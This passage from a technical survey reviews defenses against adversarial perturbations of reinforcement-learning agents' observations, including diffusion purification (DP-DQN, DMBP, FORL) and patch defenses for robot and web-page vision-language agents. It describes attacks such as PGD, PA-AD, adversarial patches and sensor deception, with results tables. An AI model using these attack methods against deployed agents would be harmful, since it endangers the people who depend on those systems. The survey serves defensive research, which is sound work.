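When BP-DQN waits, an engineer can look at the 30 positions in its belief and see which one made advancing look dangerous. A recurrent policy can't be inspected this way, because an LSTM's memory is a list of numbers with no stated meaning. BP-DQN also takes the attack budget ε as an explicit input to its belief, whereas an LSTM agent learns the budget implicitly from its training attacker.

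The closest recent work on beliefs in deep reinforcement learning leaves out the attacker. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) studies how to pass a weighted set of guesses about the true state to a policy. The order of the guesses has no meaning, so an encoder must produce the same summary for any order, and the policy acts on that summary. Such a policy could use the weights, which BP-DQN ignores when it takes the minimum. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) studies an agent that has to learn how its environment changes while it tracks the state. BP-DQN also needs to know how the environment changes, and it gets this knowledge from its 30 random runs.

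The methods in both papers update the belief with Bayes' rule and a fixed observation model, so an attacker that knows the model can steer the belief. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (2025) computes which sensor readings an attacker with a limited budget should swap to lead a robot that updates its belief this way to a decoy goal. Either of the two belief-update methods could supply better guesses than BP-DQN's network does, but to withstand such an attacker it would need an update that holds for every observation model within ε, as the exact belief set does.

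## Cleaning game images with a diffusion model

For Atari games, Sun and Zheng replace the belief network with a diffusion model that cleans each screen without using earlier screens. This can work because most altered screens, unlike most altered positions in the Gridworld, are ones the game could never produce.

### How a diffusion model removes noise

A diffusion model learns to generate images by learning to undo noise. The standard kind is the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM). Its forward process takes a clean image x₀ and adds noise in many small steps:

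xᵢ = √(1 − βᵢ) xᵢ₋₁ + √βᵢ z,

where z is fresh Gaussian noise in every pixel and βᵢ is a small number that sets how much noise step i adds. The factor in front of xᵢ₋₁ fades the image slightly, which keeps the overall range of values constant. All the steps up to i combine into one:

xᵢ = √ᾱᵢ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱᵢ) n,

where n is again Gaussian noise and ᾱᵢ is the product of (1 − β) over the first i steps. In the 2020 paper that introduced DDPMs, β rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. On the usual 255-step brightness scale, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 6 after 10 steps and about 14 after 30. After 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the image's contrast remains.

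The forward process involves no learning. The network learns the way back. In training, it receives a clean image with the noise of a randomly chosen step i and predicts that noise. The loss is the squared difference between its prediction n̂(xᵢ, i) and the noise actually added. A reverse step then uses the prediction to produce a slightly cleaner image:

xᵢ₋₁ = [xᵢ − βᵢ / √(1 − ᾱᵢ) · n̂(xᵢ, i)] / √(1 − βᵢ) + √βᵢ z.

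Each reverse step subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise, so two runs from the same start give different images. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and takes all 1,000 reverse steps. A model trained on Pong produces a random Pong screen this way, which is useless to an agent that needs the ball's current position.

Purification instead adds a small amount of forward noise to the perturbed image, then runs only the last few reverse steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced this method for image classifiers under the name DiffPure. Large features such as a paddle survive the noise, so the model restores them where they were. The perturbation is about as small as the added noise, so the model removes both together. *Purify++* (2023) states that the noise must be strong enough to overwhelm the attack.

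Too much noise erases details that the policy needs. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) argues that adding the same amount of noise to every pixel damages normal pixels as well, while weak noise alone does not stop the attack. It therefore varies the amount across the image. The range of workable noise levels depends on the images and is wide for simple game screens.

### Why a perturbed screen is rarely a possible one

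Sun and Zheng count a screen as valid if some way of playing can reach it from some starting state. Their example is a white bar in Pong whose brightness is always 236 out of 255. An attacker who can change each pixel's brightness by up to 15/255 can set the bar's pixels to anything from 221 to 251, but only 236 can occur in the game.

Smaller budgets do not help the attacker much here. At 1/255, each of a screen's 7,056 pixels can stay the same, go up by one or go down by one, which gives about 3⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible screens, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Even if Pong could produce a trillion different screens, almost none of the perturbed screens would be among them. Attackers do not choose perturbations at random, but searching for the one that most disrupts a Q-network does not favor valid screens.

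A single pixel shows how a denoiser can use this. Suppose the pixel can only be 87, an invented value for the background, or 236, and that both are equally common. It reads 221. If the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 15, the likelihood of this reading is proportional to exp(−(221 − v)² / (2 × 15²)), where v is the true value:

- For v = 236, the exponent is −15²/450 = −0.5.
- For v = 87, the exponent is −134²/450 ≈ −39.9.

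The reading is therefore about e³⁹, or roughly 10¹⁷, times more likely if the clean value is 236 than if it is 87. A network trained on squared error learns to predict the average noise over all the clean images that could explain its input, weighted by their probability. Here, practically all the weight falls on a noise value of −15, and subtracting that gives 236 again, even though the attacker has used the whole budget. To make 87 the likelier value, the attacker would have to push the reading below the midpoint of 161.5, a change of 75 steps.

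The same calculation works for whole objects. Suppose two valid screens differ in m pixels, each by D brightness steps, and the attacker moves all m pixels by ε toward the false screen. With noise of standard deviation σ, the reading still favors the true screen by a factor of

exp[m D (D − 2ε) / (2σ²)].

With D = 149 and ε = 15, each additional pixel multiplies the factor by e³⁹. The argument fails once D is smaller than 2ε, because the false screen then becomes the likelier one, and more pixels make it likelier still. At a budget of 15, an attacker could erase or add an object that is less than 30 steps brighter than its background. Pong's objects stand out far more than that, but a gray car on a gray road in a camera image may not.

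The calculation assumes a perfect denoiser. A real one is trained on a limited sample of screens and may alter a rare but genuine screen to look more like a common one. The argument also does not apply to an attacker who replaces the screen with a different valid one, because that image contains no noise to remove.

### From the perturbed screen to an action

Sun and Zheng call their method diffusion-assisted pessimistic DQN, or DP-DQN. They first train an ordinary DQN without attacks and let it play 30 clean runs. The screens from these runs train the diffusion model, which needs only single screens and not complete runs. Then the robust policy trains for a million frames, starting from the ordinary DQN. Each time step goes as follows:

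1. Attack. As in BP-DQN's training, a PGD search finds a harmful perturbation, here within 1/255. The search targets the Q-network alone and ignores the denoiser.
2. Add noise. The agent adds a little Gaussian noise to every pixel.
3. Denoise. The diffusion model takes k reverse steps from this screen, with k far below the full number. It does so four times, and because the process is random, the agent gets four slightly different purified screens.
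4. Choose. The four screens take the place of the belief set, and the agent picks the action with the best worst-case value over them.
5. Store. The agent runs the true screens from before and after the move through the reverse process too, and saves these purified versions in its replay buffer, the store of past moves from which a DQN learns.

A denoiser slightly changes even clean screens, so a Q-network trained on unprocessed screens would receive unfamiliar images once a denoiser was added. The last step removes this mismatch by training on purified screens, much as BP-DQN removes the mismatch between true and perturbed positions. After training, the agent repeats only steps 2 to 4.

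In the experiments, the standard version of DP-DQN skips step 2 and adds no noise. The reverse process then treats the attacker's perturbation as the noise, as in the one-pixel example. The model takes 10 reverse steps at the two smaller budgets and 30 at the largest. Sun and Zheng therefore adjusted the denoising to ε, although in principle the method does not require knowing it.

In Pong, the perturbed and true screens were also closer together after purification than before at all three budgets. The comparison after purification uses purified versions of both screens, so it measures how similar the Q-network's inputs are. That similarity matters most to the policy, but the comparison wouldn't reveal an error that the denoiser makes in both screens.

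Running a large network 10 or 30 times for every action is slow. The fast version of DP-DQN uses progressive distillation, which Tim Salimans and Jonathan Ho introduced in 2022. A student network learns to do in one step what its teacher does in two, and then becomes the teacher of the next student. Each round halves the number of steps, from 1,024 to 512, then 256, and so on down to 8. During training, the fast version adds noise with a standard deviation of 5/255 and removes it with one step of the 64-step model, which replaces 16 of the original steps. It plays more than ten times faster than the standard version, but its image quality is somewhat lower.

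### Results in Pong and Freeway

The tables give average scores over ten episodes, with attack budgets in units of 1/255.

| Pong | No attack | PGD 1 | PGD 3 | PGD 15 | PA-AD 1 | PA-AD 3 | PA-AD 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −21 | −18.2 | −19 | −21 |
| SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −20.8 | 21 | 18.7 | −20 |
| WocaR | 21 | 21 | 21 | −21 | 21 | 19.7 | −21 |
| RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 | −19 |
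| DP-DQN | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.3 |
| DP-DQN, fast | 20.8 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 18.2 |

In Freeway, the player crosses a busy road as often as possible and earns a point for each crossing.

| Freeway | No attack | PGD 1 | PGD 3 | PGD 15 | PA-AD 1 | PA-AD 3 | PA-AD 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 0 |
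| WocaR | 31.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 21.6 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 21.6 |
| RADIAL | 33.4 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 21.6 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 21.6 |
| DP-DQN | 28.8 | 29.1 | 29 | 28.9 | 28.6 | 28.3 | 28.8 |
| DP-DQN, fast | 31.2 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 30.7 | 30.8 | 31.4 | 28.9 |

At the largest budget, purification clearly performs better. Under PGD in Pong, DP-DQN scores 19.7 and SA-DQN scores −20.8. The standard deviations are about half a point, so ten episodes are more than enough to establish a gap of 40 points. Results under MinBest at the same budget are similar.

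In Freeway, WocaR and RADIAL both score 21.6, probably because they ignore the screen rather than because they are partially robust. Sun and Zheng found that the WocaR agent had learned to move forward whatever the screen showed, which earns around 21 points, and RADIAL's identical score suggests that it does the same. The useful figure for DP-DQN is therefore its lead of about seven crossings over that strategy.

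At 1/255 and 3/255, RADIAL, the best trained policy, does better than DP-DQN. It keeps a perfect score in Pong under both attacks in the table. In Freeway it never drops below 32.8 at these budgets, even under MinBest, while the standard DP-DQN stays around 29 and the fast version between 30 and 31.4. The paper's main results table leaves out RADIAL. Once RADIAL is included, the paper's claim that DP-DQN outperforms the baselines under strong attacks such as PA-AD does not hold at these two budgets. RADIAL's scores come from models that Oikarinen and colleagues had already trained, so they do not show how well a RADIAL agent trained for 15/255 would have done.

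DP-DQN also loses some performance when there is no attack. Compared with plain DQN, the standard version scores about one point lower in Pong and five lower in Freeway, while the fast version loses almost nothing in Pong and about three points in Freeway. Smaller differences, such as those between the two versions in Pong, are often within the variation between episodes. Sun and Zheng used a single DP-DQN policy for each game and version at every budget, so the standard deviations don't measure variation between training runs.

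The fast version holds up fairly well when the agent is also attacked during training. Sun and Zheng had tested this case in Gridworld, and they repeated the test in Freeway with an attack budget of 1/255 during training. The agent stored purified versions of the perturbed screens instead of the true screens. It lost at most about three points in every test but one. Under PA-AD at 15/255, its score fell from 28.9 to 23.6, close to the score of the agent that ignores the screen.

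### Purification does most of the work

In Pong under PA-AD at 15/255, Sun and Zheng tested the denoiser and the pessimistic choice separately:

| Version | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimism only | −21 | 0 |
| Purification only | 18.8 | 1.6 |
| Both | 19.3 | 0.8 |

The purification-only agent is a plain DQN that receives one denoised screen. It had no robust training, but it comes within half a point of the full method. With ten episodes each, that difference is smaller than its uncertainty. In the Gridworld, by contrast, neither part of the method was enough alone.

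The one-pixel calculation suggests why. When the perturbed screen has only one plausible explanation, the four purified screens are nearly identical, so the worst of them leads to the same action as any other. Pessimism matters when the candidates differ in something important, such as which side of a wall the agent is on. The pessimism-only agent, by contrast, guarded against random screens within ε of the one it saw, which are noisy images unlike anything in its training. However, the test covers only one game and one attack, and pessimism might help more in a game with fainter objects.

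*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* later measured how often an attack on Freeway makes DP-DQN choose a different action than it would on the true screen. PGD, MinBest and PA-AD at 15/255 changed between 3% and 10% of its actions. Rotating the screen by one degree changed 27%, and shifting it slightly changed 22%, although the score fell only to about 27 in both cases. Rotating or shifting the screen moves the edges of objects, which changes some pixels by far more than ε, so the denoiser no longer has a small error to remove. The realistic altered screens the paper proposes do much more damage.

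### Purifiers in front of larger policies

If a denoiser alone can protect a plain DQN, an engineer could in principle put one in front of any existing policy without changing it. This is attractive for large models that are expensive to retrain, and several groups tried it in 2025 and 2026.

*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025) combines three filters that need less computation than a diffusion model. One adds small random noise to the observation. Another passes it through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. The third keeps only the directions in which clean observations vary most. The agent acts on the average of the three results. Averaging can reduce the effect of any one filter's mistakes, but it can also produce an invalid observation, which purification is meant to avoid.

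Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested diffusion purifiers for an agent that reads a web page as an image and picks one of five products. The agent is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, and each test is a single decision. The attacker changed the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, knowing the agent's model but not the defense. With a purifier based on *Divide and Conquer*, the agent still chose correctly on 85% of the attacked pages. With filters that need less compute, such as JPEG compression, it chose correctly on at most 40% at settings that lowered accuracy on clean pages no more than the purifier did. Stronger JPEG compression raised this to 68%, but lowered accuracy on clean pages by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 3 for the purifier.

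At a budget of 64, the contrast argument applies only to differences of more than 128 brightness steps, which is far too restrictive for an ordinary photo. The purifier's success therefore depends partly on the attacker not targeting it. Lin and colleagues also found that varying the noise across the image, the central idea of *Divide and Conquer*, added no robustness on these pages over uniform noise.

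Their results on clean images show a problem that is not apparent on Atari screens. Diffusion models usually work at a fixed, low resolution, and existing purifiers shrink the image to fit. On photographs with text, shrinking to 256 by 256 pixels lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 percentage points, even without an attack. Purifying the image in overlapping tiles at its original size lowered accuracy by only 4 points, but this required 20 purified versions and a vote among the resulting answers. With a single version, accuracy fell by about 11 points on average. Like DP-DQN, the agent uses several purified images, but it follows the most common answer instead of guarding against the worst case.

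For robots, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, placed a restoration network between the camera and the policy. A vision-language-action model is a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The restoration network learned from pairs of clean and artificially damaged frames. Success rates on ten simulated manipulation tasks for one such policy, π0.5, were:

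| Damage to the image | Without restoration | With restoration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% |
| Black lines over half the image | 2% | 87% |
| Black square in the center | 65% | 89% |
| Water drops | 68% | 87% |
| Gaussian noise | 87% | 79% |

The damage imitates faulty sensors and dirty lenses rather than an optimized attack. Restoration helps most when the policy fails badly, but it hurts performance when the policy already handles the damage, as with Gaussian noise. It also lowered the success rate of a smaller policy, SmolVLA, on undamaged images from 43% to 33%. The result for the black square calls for some caution because the square hides that part of the image completely. The network can only fill it with what such scenes usually contain, which it learned from successful runs of the same ten tasks. An unexpected object behind the square would probably be missing from the restored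 image.

Many attacks on robot policies use an adversarial patch, a small area where the attacker can set the pixels to any value. The argument that relies on pixel changes being small fails inside the patch, because the observed values there are no longer connected to the true ones. A defense has to find the patch and then cover or repaint it.

In *RECLAIM*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) locate an adversarial patch using the robot policy's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image affects the output. The method selects regions that attract steady attention but do not coincide with the robot's arm, whose position is known from its joints. It tests nine simple edits on each region, such as gray filling, blurring and repainting from the surroundings, and favors those that draw attention away from the region and make the policy's next action more certain. In simulated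 tasks, a patch reduced the success of the policy OpenVLA from 69% to 0, and the defense restored it to 53%. An earlier purifier that blacks out suspected patches reached 41%. With a second policy, NORA, the gain was only from 37% to 40%.

An ablation in the same paper is relevant to any method that, like DP-DQN, cleans each image separately. RECLAIM normally keeps a chosen edit for up to 20 steps and remembers earlier ones. When Zhu and colleagues made it choose again at every step, success dropped from 53% to 4%. In a game with sharp, simple screens, the denoiser makes nearly the same correction each time, but when the correction is a guess about where a patch is, a robot seems to need that guess to stay stable while it moves.

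Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, stop the policy's vision network from attending to the suspicious region instead of repainting it. On a real robot arm under a patch attack, this raised successful trials from 5 to 16 out of 20, compared with 19 when there was no patch. The method avoids inventing image content, but the policy still cannot see what is behind the patch.

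Cleaning can fail if it starts too late, even when it removes the attack completely. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, let a patch mislead a simulated robot for a set time, then removed it completely and let the same policy continue. They used only episodes that the policy could finish from the state it would have reached without a patch. The policy completed 78% of its long tasks when they removed the patch as soon as it began to affect the robot's actions, but only 36% when they waited five more blocks of actions, about two seconds. Random errors of the same size, added to the actions for the same length of time, left 90% of the tasks recoverable, so the patch had steered the robot into situations that were unusually hard to escape. DP-DQN avoids this delay by cleaning every screen from the start, but it has to run the denoiser even when nobody is attacking.

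## Reconstructing sensor readings from past states and actions

Many robots and vehicles act on a short list of numbers, such as joint angles, speeds or coordinates, instead of an image. An altered position is usually still a possible position, unlike an altered game screen, which is usually one the game could not produce. If a robot is 5.5 meters along a corridor and its sensor reads 5.9, the robot cannot detect the error from that reading alone.

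Images also contain redundant information. An attacker has to change many pixels by a lot to make the ball in Pong appear somewhere else. The observation for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, consists of only 11 numbers, and most of them measure something the others don't.

The one-pixel calculation for Pong worked because only two true values were possible, but a position can take any value. If all positions are equally common and the sensor reads too high as often as too low, the best guess after a reading of 5.9 is 5.9, so a denoiser that sees only this reading should return it unchanged.

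To do better, the denoiser needs history. Suppose the robot was at 5.0 a moment ago and then moved 0.5 forward, so that it should now be at 5.5. If this prediction has a typical error of 0.1 and the sensor has a typical error of 0.3, the best estimate weights each by the inverse square of its error. That gives the prediction a weight of 0.9 and the reading a weight of 0.1:

0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 5.9 = 5.54.

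The error shrinks from 0.4 to 0.04. A denoiser produces a single estimate instead of the set of possible positions that BP-DQN keeps, and any existing policy can use that estimate, including one with continuous actions.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In *DMBP*, Yang and Xu (2024) built such a denoiser for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded states, actions and rewards. The agent never acts in the environment during training, which suits tasks where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. The main difficulty is that a value function trained this way tends to overestimate actions that are missing from the data, and the agent cannot correct these estimates by trying the actions. Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded behavior or lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions.

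The fixed dataset also rules out training against an attacker, as ATLA does, because that requires interacting with an environment. RORL, an offline method from 2022, instead uses only the data to smooth the policy and the value function, so that nearby states lead to similar actions and values. Yang and Xu warn that the benefit of this smoothing may fade quickly as the noise grows, especially with many state and action variables.

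DMBP (Diffusion Model-Based Predictor) assumes that the recorded data are clean and that perturbations begin after training. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) handles false readings in the dataset itself, but not sensor failures after training. It uses one diffusion model to find the corrupted records, trains a second on the records that look clean, and repairs the rest before any policy learns from them.

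### How DMBP cleans a reading

At each time step, DMBP receives the new reading, the agent's last action and its own estimates of the last four states. It then works as follows:

1. Treat the reading as a true state to which the forward process has added k steps of noise. This only requires multiplying it by √ᾱₖ, the factor by which k noise steps shrink a state.
2. Predict the noise in it with a neural network that also sees the last action and the earlier estimates, and take one reverse step. Repeat until all k steps are undone.
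3. Do this 50 times in parallel and average the results.
4. Give the average to the policy, which chooses an action as if this were the true state.
5. Store the average as the newest estimate, for use at the next time step.

A sensor reading is already close to the truth, so DMBP only needs to learn about small errors. Its schedule is

βᵢ = exp(−24.552 / (i + 3.065) − 3.170),

which rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.0064 at the tenth and last. All ten steps together add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The largest random noise in Yang and Xu's main tests had a standard deviation of 0.15, so the model's training covers the tests with little to spare. An engineer still has to choose k by hand to suit the expected noise.

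Averaging removes the randomness that the reverse steps add, which could otherwise push a single estimate outside the range of plausible states. It works well when the 50 results lie close together. If they split between the two sides of a wall, the average may lie inside the wall, as with BP-DQN's averaged guesses. Small noise and a good recent history make such a split unlikely in the tasks Yang and Xu chose.

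Yang and Xu also found that a simple network predicted the noise poorly when it received all the inputs together. They think this is because the latest estimate contains much more information about the current state than the older ones do. Their final version first extracts information from the whole recent trajectory, then passes it to a second network along with a separate copy of the latest estimate.

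Unlike the Q-network in DP-DQN, the policy needs no retraining. Yang and Xu trained one denoiser for each dataset and used it to denoise the observations given to five different policies.

### Training the model on its own estimates

Using past estimates creates a new problem, because an error in one estimate affects the next. In the corridor, the prediction starts from the last estimated position and has a weight of 0.9, so 0.9 of the last error carries over. If each step also adds a new error of 0.01, the error follows

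eₜ₊₁ = 0.9eₜ + 0.01.

If each step adds an error of 0.01 and 90% of the previous error carries over, the total error grows from zero to 0.01, 0.019, 0.027 and so on, and levels off at 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1, ten times what a single step adds. If all of the previous error carried over, the total would keep growing and reach 10 after 1,000 steps.

Ordinary diffusion training would not reveal this, because the dataset contains the true past states and the network would learn to clean each reading given a perfect history. Such training reduces the new error of 0.01 but does not penalize the carry-over of 0.9, and may even increase it. A true history predicts the next state almost perfectly, so the network can lower its training loss by relying on the history and giving little weight to the noisy reading. After deployment, the history consists of estimates, and only the reading can correct them.

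DMBP therefore trains on short stretches of M consecutive states. The first state in a stretch has its true history. For each later one, the model's own estimates replace the true states as they become available. The loss adds up the errors over the stretch:

L = ‖n̂(xₜ; true history) − nₜ‖² + Σ from m = t+1 to t+M−1 of ‖n̂(xₘ; history with estimates) − nₘ‖².

Here xₘ is the true state sₘ after i steps of forward noise, nₘ is the noise added, and n̂ is the network's prediction of it, which also depends on i and the last action. Training draws i at random and uses the same i for the whole stretch. Running the full reverse process for every estimate would take too long, so the model removes the predicted noise in one jump:

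s̄ₘ = [xₘ − √(1 − ᾱᵢ) n̂(xₘ; history)] / √ᾱᵢ.

With a history of four states, the fifth state in a stretch already depends entirely on estimates. The loss now penalizes carry-over as well as new errors. In the corridor example, reducing the carry-over from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the final error to 0.05. Halving the new error would have the same effect.

Yang and Xu tested this on Hopper with data from an expert policy, where errors accumulate more readily than in their other tasks. With M = 1, which is ordinary training, the denoiser's errors accumulated severely, and the problem got worse as training continued. That fits the explanation that the network learns to rely on its history. With M = 6, some estimates were still wrong, but they did not ruin later ones. Longer stretches made almost no further difference. Yang and Xu used M = 6 for Hopper, 4 for the two-legged Walker2d and 2 for HalfCheetah.

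### Results under random noise

The main tests used these three simulated robots from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Scores are normalized so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. For each robot, one dataset came from an expert policy, and another, called medium-replay, contains everything a policy did while learning to perform moderately well.

Four of the base policies, BCQ, CQL, TD3+BC and Diffusion QL, differ mainly in how they avoid unfamiliar actions. The fifth, RORL, is the only one designed to withstand perturbations. The table shows scores for Diffusion QL and RORL under Gaussian noise, at the larger of the two levels Yang and Xu tested for each dataset. Each score averages 100 runs, 20 for each of five saved versions of the policy.

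| Task and data | Noise | Diffusion QL, clean | Noisy | Noisy, with DMBP | RORL, clean | Noisy | Noisy, with DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.10 | 92.9 | 3.3 | 39.8 | 108.5 | 3.7 | 32.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 0.15 | 47.7 | 24.2 | 44.6 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 58.4 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.10 | 104.9 | 24.0 | 56.1 | 110.4 | 24.1 | 37.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 0.15 | 95.7 | 17.9 | 72.2 | 103.1 | 51.1 | 104.2 |
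| Walker2d, expert | 0.15 | 109.6 | 30.5 | 94.5 | 104.8 | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 0.15 | 93.1 | 19.2 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 89.4 | 89.0 |

DMBP recovers most of the score lost to noise when trained on medium-replay data. With expert data from HalfCheetah and Hopper, it helps a lot but leaves the agent far below its clean score, even though the noise is smaller. This is probably because an expert visits a narrow range of states, so once an error pushes the robot outside that range, neither the denoiser nor the policy was trained on anything similar. Medium-replay data comes from a policy that is still learning and often makes mistakes, so it includes many bad states and ways to recover from them.

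An ordinary policy that acts on readings denoised by DMBP can also do better than a robustly trained policy without DMBP. On HalfCheetah with medium-replay data, Diffusion QL with DMBP scores 44.6 under noise and RORL alone scores 30.3, although RORL scores higher without noise. On Walker2d with medium-replay data, RORL already scores as well with noise as without, so DMBP has no loss to recover. The main results do not include DMBP's scores on clean readings, so they don't show how much the denoiser lowers return when there is no noise.

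### Results under attack

Yang and Xu also tested two attacks that change each reading by at most ε. Both draw 20 random perturbations at every step. The maximum-action-difference attack picks the one that changes the policy's action most. The minimum-Q attack picks the one whose state and resulting action have the lowest estimated value. Each entry below gives the score without DMBP, then with it.

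| Task and data | ε | Diffusion QL, action difference | Diffusion QL, minimum Q | RORL, action difference | RORL, minimum Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.05 | 4.3 → 62.9 | 8.0 → 71.1 | 14.1 → 54.3 | 9.3 → 71.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 0.10 | 22.3 → 34.5 | 37.0 → 38.6 | 22.5 → 62.3 | 34.0 → 63.2 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.05 | 36.8 → 37.1 | 66.7 → 59.2 | 36.6 → 59.0 | 79.8 → 59.4 |
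| Hopper, medium-replay | 0.10 | 9.9 → 38.3 | 51.2 → 62.5 | 51.6 → 97.5 | 98.3 → 103.2 |
| Walker2d, expert | 0.10 | 36.6 → 88.2 | 101.1 → 102.4 | 61.9 → 83.8 | 91.8 → 89.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 0.15 | 7.2 → 66.1 | 47.2 → 68.0 | 81.9 → 90.5 | 82.3 → 89.6 |

The gains are smallest on Hopper with expert data. DMBP does not improve Diffusion QL's score under the action-difference attack, and Diffusion QL and RORL both score lower with it under the minimum-Q attack. RORL's large drop, from 79.8 to 59.4, may be partly chance, since the standard deviations are 33 and 22. But it is also plausible that DMBP does real harm here, because errors accumulate most readily on this dataset.

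These attacks are weaker than their names suggest. A HalfCheetah observation contains 17 numbers, and setting each one to its upper or lower limit alone gives 131,072 combinations, so 20 random draws cover almost none of them. On Hopper with expert data, uniform random noise lowered Diffusion QL's score to 53.2, and the minimum-Q attack did less damage with perturbations of the same size. A state with a low estimated value does not necessarily lead the policy to a bad action. Yang and Xu do let the attacker pass all 20 perturbations through DMBP and pick the most harmful result. The attacker therefore takes the denoiser into account, but it searches poorly and plans only one step ahead.

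### Filling in missing readings

A broken sensor may deliver nothing at all. DMBP can fill such a gap with a technique from image editing, where a diffusion model repaints a missing part of a photo to match the rest. For this task the noise schedule continues to 100 steps, by which point a state is mostly noise. The process starts from pure noise and repeats the following at each step:

1. For the working sensors, take the actual readings and add the amount of noise that belongs to this step.
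2. For the missing ones, take a reverse step with the network, which again sees the last action and the earlier estimates.
3. Join the two parts into one state.
4. Add one step of noise to the joined state and clean it again, several times over.

The last step makes the parts fit together. Without it, the network would fill in the missing values before properly accounting for the known ones. More repetitions improve the fit but take more computation.

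Yang and Xu hid between one and five sensor readings, out of 11 for Hopper and 17 for the other robots, from the second time step until the end of the run. When hiding one reading, they tested each reading in turn. When hiding more, they tested 30 randomly chosen groups. Policies without DMBP received zeros in place of the missing readings. With medium-replay data, CQL and RORL combined with DMBP scored only slightly lower than they did with all sensors working.

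Missing readings are in one respect easier to handle than false ones, because the missing values are already identified and the denoiser can treat the others as correct. If a sensor reported plausible false values instead, the defense would first have to identify the faulty sensor.

### When the error stays the same

History can average out much of the random noise, but a badly calibrated sensor may read too high by the same amount every time. Suppose every reading in the corridor is 0.1 too high. The reading has a weight of 0.1, so each step adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the error, and 0.9 of the old error carries over. The error therefore approaches 0.1, the full offset. Changing the weights affects how fast the error grows but not its final size, unless the robot ignores its sensor.

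A constant shift also kept BP-DQN's belief set from shrinking, and again only the map could reveal the shift. An offset in joint angles may be detectable sooner, because gravity affects a raised arm differently from a lowered one.

*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) introduces FORL, a method for cases where an unknown offset shifts the readings throughout an episode and a new offset replaces it in the next. The agent starts at a random place, so it cannot infer the offset from its first reading. It learns the true offsets of past episodes only after a delay, as when a technician recalibrates a sensor at intervals.

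One of FORL's two sources of information is Lag-Llama, an existing forecasting model trained on many kinds of time series. Lag-Llama uses past offsets to predict a set of possible offsets for the coming episodes. FORL subtracts each of these from the current reading to get a set of forecast states.

The other source is a diffusion model trained on the clean dataset. It sees the agent's recent actions and how the readings changed after each, but not the readings themselves. A constant offset cancels out of these changes:

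oₜ − oₜ₋₁ = (sₜ + b) − (sₜ₋₁ + b) = sₜ − sₜ₋₁.

If the robot moves north for three steps and then stops against a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall. A maze may have four such places, and the 50 candidate states that the diffusion model generates should cluster around them. DMBP would average its 50 results, but FORL keeps the candidates separate because their average could be a place where the robot cannot be.

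FORL combines the two sources by selecting, for each coordinate, the forecast closest to any candidate. If the forecasts put the robot at 3.8, 4.2 or 4.9 meters and the candidates are at 1.1, 5.0 and 9.2, it picks 4.9. This uses the forecasts to rule out distant candidates and the candidates to choose among the forecasts. At the start of an episode, the diffusion model has too little history, so FORL uses the average forecast for the first 128 or 256 steps in the mazes.

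When the coordinates are treated separately, a forecast can match the candidates in every coordinate even if the robot can't be anywhere near it. For example, if the candidates are (1, 5) and (5, 1), a forecast of (1.1, 1.2) matches (1, 5) in its first coordinate and (5, 1) in its second. Ada and colleagues also tried choosing the candidate that the forecasts made most likely. This scored 38 on average over the five mazes, compared with 54 for FORL. A biased forecast could make it jump to a candidate in the wrong part of the maze, and in one task its largest position error was 9.3, compared with 2.4 for FORL.

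### FORL compared with DMBP

Ada and colleagues took the offsets from real records of electricity use and exchange rates and scaled them to the size of each environment. The agent steers a ball to a goal in the maze2d tasks, walks a four-legged robot to a goal in the antmaze tasks, and controls a robot arm in the kitchen task. The policy is always Diffusion QL, and each score is an average over five series of offsets and five training seeds.

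| Task | No correction | Forecasts only | Forecasts and DMBP | FORL | FORL without past offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d, medium | 10.0 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 |
| maze2d, large | 3.5 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 38.8 | 9.8 |
| antmaze, small | 16.1 | 44.9 | 51.4 | 75.1 | 53.6 |
| antmaze, medium | 18.9 | 42.1 | 40.1 | 48.7 | 5.0 |
| antmaze, large | 6.0 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 34.6 | 11.7 |
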